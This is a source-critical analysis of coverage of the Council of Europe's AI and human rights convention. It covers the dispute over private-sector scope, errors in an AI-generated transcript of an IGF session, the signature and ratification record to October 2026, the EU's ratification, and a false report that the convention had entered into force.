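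Its proposed amendments addressed other gaps. They would have replaced the blanket exemptions for national security and defence with restrictions that a state would have to show were necessary. They would also have added an article on health and the environment, protection for whistleblowers and a reference to human review, and strengthened the duty to provide for bans on certain uses of AI. The treaty that the ministers adopted a month later contains none of these changes.

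Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe calls for comprehensive application* gives a fair account of the opinion. It closely follows the Assembly's press release, *PACE welcomes draft convention on AI and human rights*, which is probably why it is more reliable than the deadlock item. But it leaves out the Assembly's decision not to seek a change to the clause on companies, so a reader could think that the question was still open.

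Many civil society groups wanted the convention to cover the public and private sectors equally. In ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*, published on 5 March 2024, organisations and academics asked negotiators to do this and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. They warned that the draft risked giving companies "a blank check". A Canadian letter, reported in CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs*, added that exempting companies could damage Canada's data-transfer arrangements with the EU.

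The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected on different grounds. According to the Council of Europe's parliamentary report, it pointed out that the ministers had asked for a "transversal" (cross-sector) treaty, and that limiting it to public bodies would contradict that instruction. It also feared that the general provisions would lead states to apply the Convention differently. The three declarations already differ, though it is not yet clear from them how differently companies will have to behave.

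Global Partners Digital shared most of these complaints but was "cautiously optimistic". It thought the compromise was undoubtedly better than leaving the private sector out, and that campaigners could use the declarations to press governments to choose the full obligations and to follow up with those that did not. This seems a reasonable defence of the text, although it depends on groups having the time and money to keep pressing governments in each country.

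Hoxtell makes a broader case for the compromise in an assessment published in November 2025 by the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank. He argues that flexibility made the treaty acceptable to countries with different legal systems, and that general principles may survive changes in technology better than detailed rules. He still expects the exemptions for most private-sector activity and for national security to limit the treaty's effectiveness. He thinks its value will depend heavily on whether countries outside Europe ratify it and on how states apply it at home.

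The Biden administration signed the Convention in September 2024, but the Trump administration later rescinded the executive order that American negotiators had aligned their position with, and the Dutch Treaty Database shows no American ratification. So far, the compromise has given other states an easier option without binding the United States to the Convention.

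## Coverage after adoption: a conference transcript, signatures and ratifications

After the ministers adopted the Convention, Digital Watch reported on several conference sessions about it. The most useful report, *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024), covers an hour-long session held in Riyadh on 15 December 2024 at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy. The report includes a summary, a transcript and a long analysis of who agreed with whom.

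According to a notice at the end, the "DiploAI system" generates all of this automatically from the recording, and Digital Watch presents it as the AI provided it, including spelling mistakes. This answers the question about AI that the About page leaves open, at least for session reports. The same notice appears on *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024), Digital Watch's report from a European forum held that June.

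The forum's organisers also published captions of the December session, IGF's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024). The captions have errors and gaps of their own, but they name most of the speakers, so readers can use them to check Digital Watch's version.

### What the officials said

Thomas Schneider, who had chaired the negotiations, moderated a panel of officials from six countries. According to the IGF (2024) schedule, the panellists had represented their governments in CAI. The panel included nobody from a company or a campaign group, so its warm view of the treaty isn't surprising. Only two of the six governments, the American and the British, had signed by then.

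Allison Peters of the US State Department described the Convention as a "shared baseline" for AI that respects human rights. She expected much of its value to come from later cooperation between governments, as with the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. The Biden administration had about five weeks left, and Peters assured the audience that both American parties shared these priorities.

David Fairchild of Canada explained why the text is so general. Treaty negotiators often start from existing national laws, but most states had no AI legislation, so there was "no floor" and CAI had to build one. He compared the result to agreeing on what a cat looks like and leaving its colour to each country. He admitted that the treaty could have been stronger, but thought it could also have been weaker.

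Brendan Dowling, Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs, saw the purpose as setting expectations early. Governments had trusted technology companies to protect rights when software and social media were new, he said, and had "learnt the hard way" that this didn't work. Mauricio Gibson of the United Kingdom put more weight on economic growth, which he thought depended on public trust in AI. His government had wanted clear wording without too much detail, so that countries with little AI regulation could join.

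The officials said less about plans. Tetsushi Hirano, speaking by video, said that Japan was speeding up its internal process for signing, and Japan signed eight weeks later. Before his connection failed, he said he expected the hard part to be turning principles such as transparency and reliability into working practice, which would require expertise in both law and technology.

Schneider asked Işıl Selen Denemeç how Türkiye would implement the Convention. Denemeç described the country's 2021 AI strategy, planned changes to its laws, a framework for assessing AI's impact, and guidelines on accountability for algorithms. She called a binding treaty "essential" but did not say when Türkiye would sign. Neither Türkiye nor Australia had signed by October 2026. When Schneider asked about British plans for the coming months, Gibson mentioned a new Regulatory Innovation Office and gave no date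 for ratification.

A developer in the audience asked how the treaty would affect daily coding. Peters pointed to HUDERIA, the risk assessment method that CAI was still writing. The United States wanted it to be compatible with other countries' methods. Schneider said the committee had just adopted a 20-page guidance document and would work with technical standards bodies to add detailed questionnaires in 2025. Gibson mentioned the research exemption, which he said did not cover all research.

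On the panel, Fairchild described the Conference of the Parties as a yearly forum that companies, technical experts and civil society would attend. The treaty, as adopted, does not require yearly meetings or guarantee these groups a place at the conference. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes it "whenever necessary", or when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks for it. The conference is to facilitate cooperation with outside groups, including through public hearings "where appropriate". It could still adopt rules that match Fairchild's description.

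Nigel Casimire of the Caribbean Telecommunications Union asked whether countries that joined later could have the treaty adjusted. Fairchild answered that they could take part in the conference's continuing review. He didn't mention that an amendment needs the approval of the Committee of Ministers and acceptance by every party, so a newcomer could propose a change but any other party could block it.

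### Companies in the transcript and the summary

The dispute over private companies hardly came up. Schneider was probably alluding to it when he said that the United States had been very active in the negotiations, "as we have been able to read also in some journals". No one explained the choice that Article 3 gives each state or said which option their government would take.

Still, parts of the transcript bear on the dispute. Dowling argued that "we shouldn't expect commercial entities to be the guardians of rights and privacy". He added that the treaty sets out how governments expect "all platforms" to behave, which makes it sound as if the treaty binds companies directly. Peters gave nearly the opposite impression in her closing remarks, saying that the treaty deals with AI use by "public sector actors meaning governments". Neither description matches the compromise in Article 3, which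 treats public bodies and private companies differently.

Gibson recalled that the British had brought a group of delegations together in the "11th hour" to find common ground on "how we could apply the convention" without losing important countries. He probably meant the scope clause, since the negotiators settled it last and the United Kingdom had backed the American position. If so, this is a participant's account of how the compromise came about, and it flatters his own government.

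The summary omits all of these remarks, so someone who read nothing else would not learn that there had been a dispute over companies. The summary mentions companies only in a quotation from Peters, who said that the treaty still allows them to innovate. The analysis further down rates disagreement among the speakers as "relatively low", which is fair for that session but not for the negotiations.

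### Names and quotations

The transcript assigns many passages to the wrong person. The software seems to have had trouble telling voices apart, and it labeled most of the panelists "AUDIENCE".

| Passage | Label in the transcript | Actual speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's opening statement | Schneider | Dowling |
| US opening statement | AUDIENCE | Peters |
| Canada's opening statement | AUDIENCE, then Schneider | Fairchild |
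| Question to Türkiye | AUDIENCE | Schneider |
| Statements by Türkiye, Japan and the UK | AUDIENCE | Denemeç, Hirano and Gibson |
| Remarks on the research exemption | Schneider | Gibson |
| "Public sector actors" | AUDIENCE | Peters |

A journalist who trusted the speaker labels would quote the Swiss chair as saying that companies cannot be guardians of rights, but the Australian ambassador said it. A search for "Peters" would find her answer to the developer but miss her main statement and the phrase about the public sector.

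The summary gets most of the names right, but the analysis treats "AUDIENCE" as one participant and credits it with more than 4,300 words, against 381 for Peters. It reports that Peters and "AUDIENCE" agree on balancing innovation with safeguards, although part of what it attributes to "AUDIENCE" is Peters's own opening statement. Its findings of agreement and disagreement therefore cannot be used as evidence of governments' positions.

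The analysis also presents a question as a claim. Lina Viltrakienė, Lithuania's ambassador for the digital economy, asked how the Convention could help against disinformation, but the analysis attributes to her the statement that the treaty "addresses the challenge of AI-driven disinformation". Schneider answered her question by saying that the treaty contains one very general reference to protecting democratic processes. Dowling warned that governments can use the fight against disinformation as a pretext for censorship.

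Neither version's wording is always better. Digital Watch misnames the developer's employer, the Max Delbrück Center, as the "Max Tilburg Center" and omits two sentences of Hirano's statement that the captions preserve. The IGF captions have large gaps in the American and British statements and give the US "Risk Management Framework" as a "risk mismanagement framework". A writer can take the words from Digital Watch and the speaker's name from the captions, but should check important quotations against the recording before printing them.

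### Who has signed

Ten parties signed the Convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe listed seven of its members (Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino and the United Kingdom), along with Israel, the United States and the European Union.

Eleven more had signed by 23 October 2026, when someone stored a copy of the Dutch Treaty Database, the Dutch government's treaty register.

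| Date | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | The ten in Vilnius | 10 |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | 11 |
| 11 February 2025 | Canada, Japan | 13 |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | 14 |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | 15 |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | 16 |
| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay | 17 |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | 18 |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | 19 |
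| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | 20 |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | 21 |

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), published that September, gives the same total. Canada and Japan signed in Paris, where France was hosting an international AI summit (Council of Europe, 2025).

Fifteen of the 21 signatories are Council of Europe member states outside the EU, which signed on behalf of all its members. Only four member states outside the EU had not signed: Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. Support was weaker outside the Council of Europe, where five of the eleven states that helped negotiate the treaty had signed. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru had not.

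Digital Watch is a poor source for this record. It doesn't seem to have published a news item on the signing in Vilnius or on Switzerland's signature, and in May 2026 its process page still described the Vilnius ceremony as a future event. Its readers could learn of the ceremony from the December session report, where Viltrakienė proudly called the treaty the "Vilnius Convention".

A sister project, Civil Society Alliances for Digital Empowerment (CADE), did better. It reported Switzerland's signature, and its *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe’s AI Framework Convention* (2025) correctly counts that country as the eighteenth signatory. CADE is a consortium that helps civil society groups take part in internet governance. Digital Watch's *CADE Mapping and Baseline Study Report launch* (2025) describes it as "led by Diplo", the foundation that also runs Digital Watch's parent platform.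 CADE has its own website and partners, so its articles don't count as Digital Watch coverage.

### The EU's ratification

The EU was the only signatory to have ratified the convention by 23 October 2026. The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026. CADE's *European Parliament backs EU accession to Council of Europe AI convention* (2026) accurately reported that vote as one step in the EU's internal procedure. EU governments approved the convention on 21 April. The EU ratified it on 15 May in Chișinău, where the Council of Europe's ministers were meeting, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

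The Council of the European Union, which consists of ministers from EU states and is separate from the Council of Europe, gave the governments' approval in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). Under the decision, the EU itself can join the Convention but its member states cannot join separately, on the grounds that the Convention overlaps heavily with the AI Act and other EU law and could affect those common rules.

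If each party had one vote in the Conference of the Parties, the EU's 27 countries would together have the same weight as San Marino, so the EU will ask for 27 votes. It may not get them, because the conference must adopt its rules by consensus and a single party could refuse. If it doesn't, the decision requires the European Commission to propose that EU states join alongside the EU. The decision also bars the Commission from discussing national security at the conference, which fits the exemption that EU governments had wanted in the treaty.

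CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* wrongly described the EU, "alongside individual member states", as now formally party to the treaty. No individual state had ratified, and EU states are not supposed to. The EU had consented to be bound, but it becomes a party only when the Convention enters into force.

### What entry into force still requires

The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states. According to the October 2026 record, the treaty therefore needed four more ratifications, including at least three from member states.

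The Convention would take effect if Norway, the United Kingdom, Ukraine and Japan ratified it. Ratifications by Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay would also bring the total to five, but would not be enough because none of those countries belongs to the Council of Europe.

Even if the last of the four arrived on 15 December 2026, the waiting period would delay entry into force until 1 April 2027.

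The EU's decision makes the threshold harder to reach. All 27 EU states are leaving ratification to the EU, so the three ratifications required from Council of Europe members must come from the other 19. The fallback that would let EU states join wouldn't help, because it depends on a dispute over the rules of the Conference of the Parties, which won't exist until the treaty is in force. In Riyadh, Fairchild called the number of ratifications required "very low", but two years after the signing in Vilnius there had been only one.

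In February 2025, the Swiss government announced in the Federal Office of Communications' *AI regulation* (2025) that it would ratify the convention and make the necessary changes to Swiss law. Public consultation on those changes was due to begin by the end of 2026, according to CADE's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Parliament would then have to consider them, so Switzerland is unlikely to be among the next few to ratify.

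### The false report of November 2025

According to an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), the Convention had enough ratifications, including those of the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova, and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The article is on the website of BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems.

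For that date to be right, the fifth ratification would have to have come in July 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database lists no ratifications before May 2026. The United Kingdom, Norway and Moldova had only signed, and France had not signed. The update also says the convention opened for signature in May 2024, which is when the ministers adopted the text. A copy of Werner's page stored in August 2026, a year after the update, still had the claim at the top.
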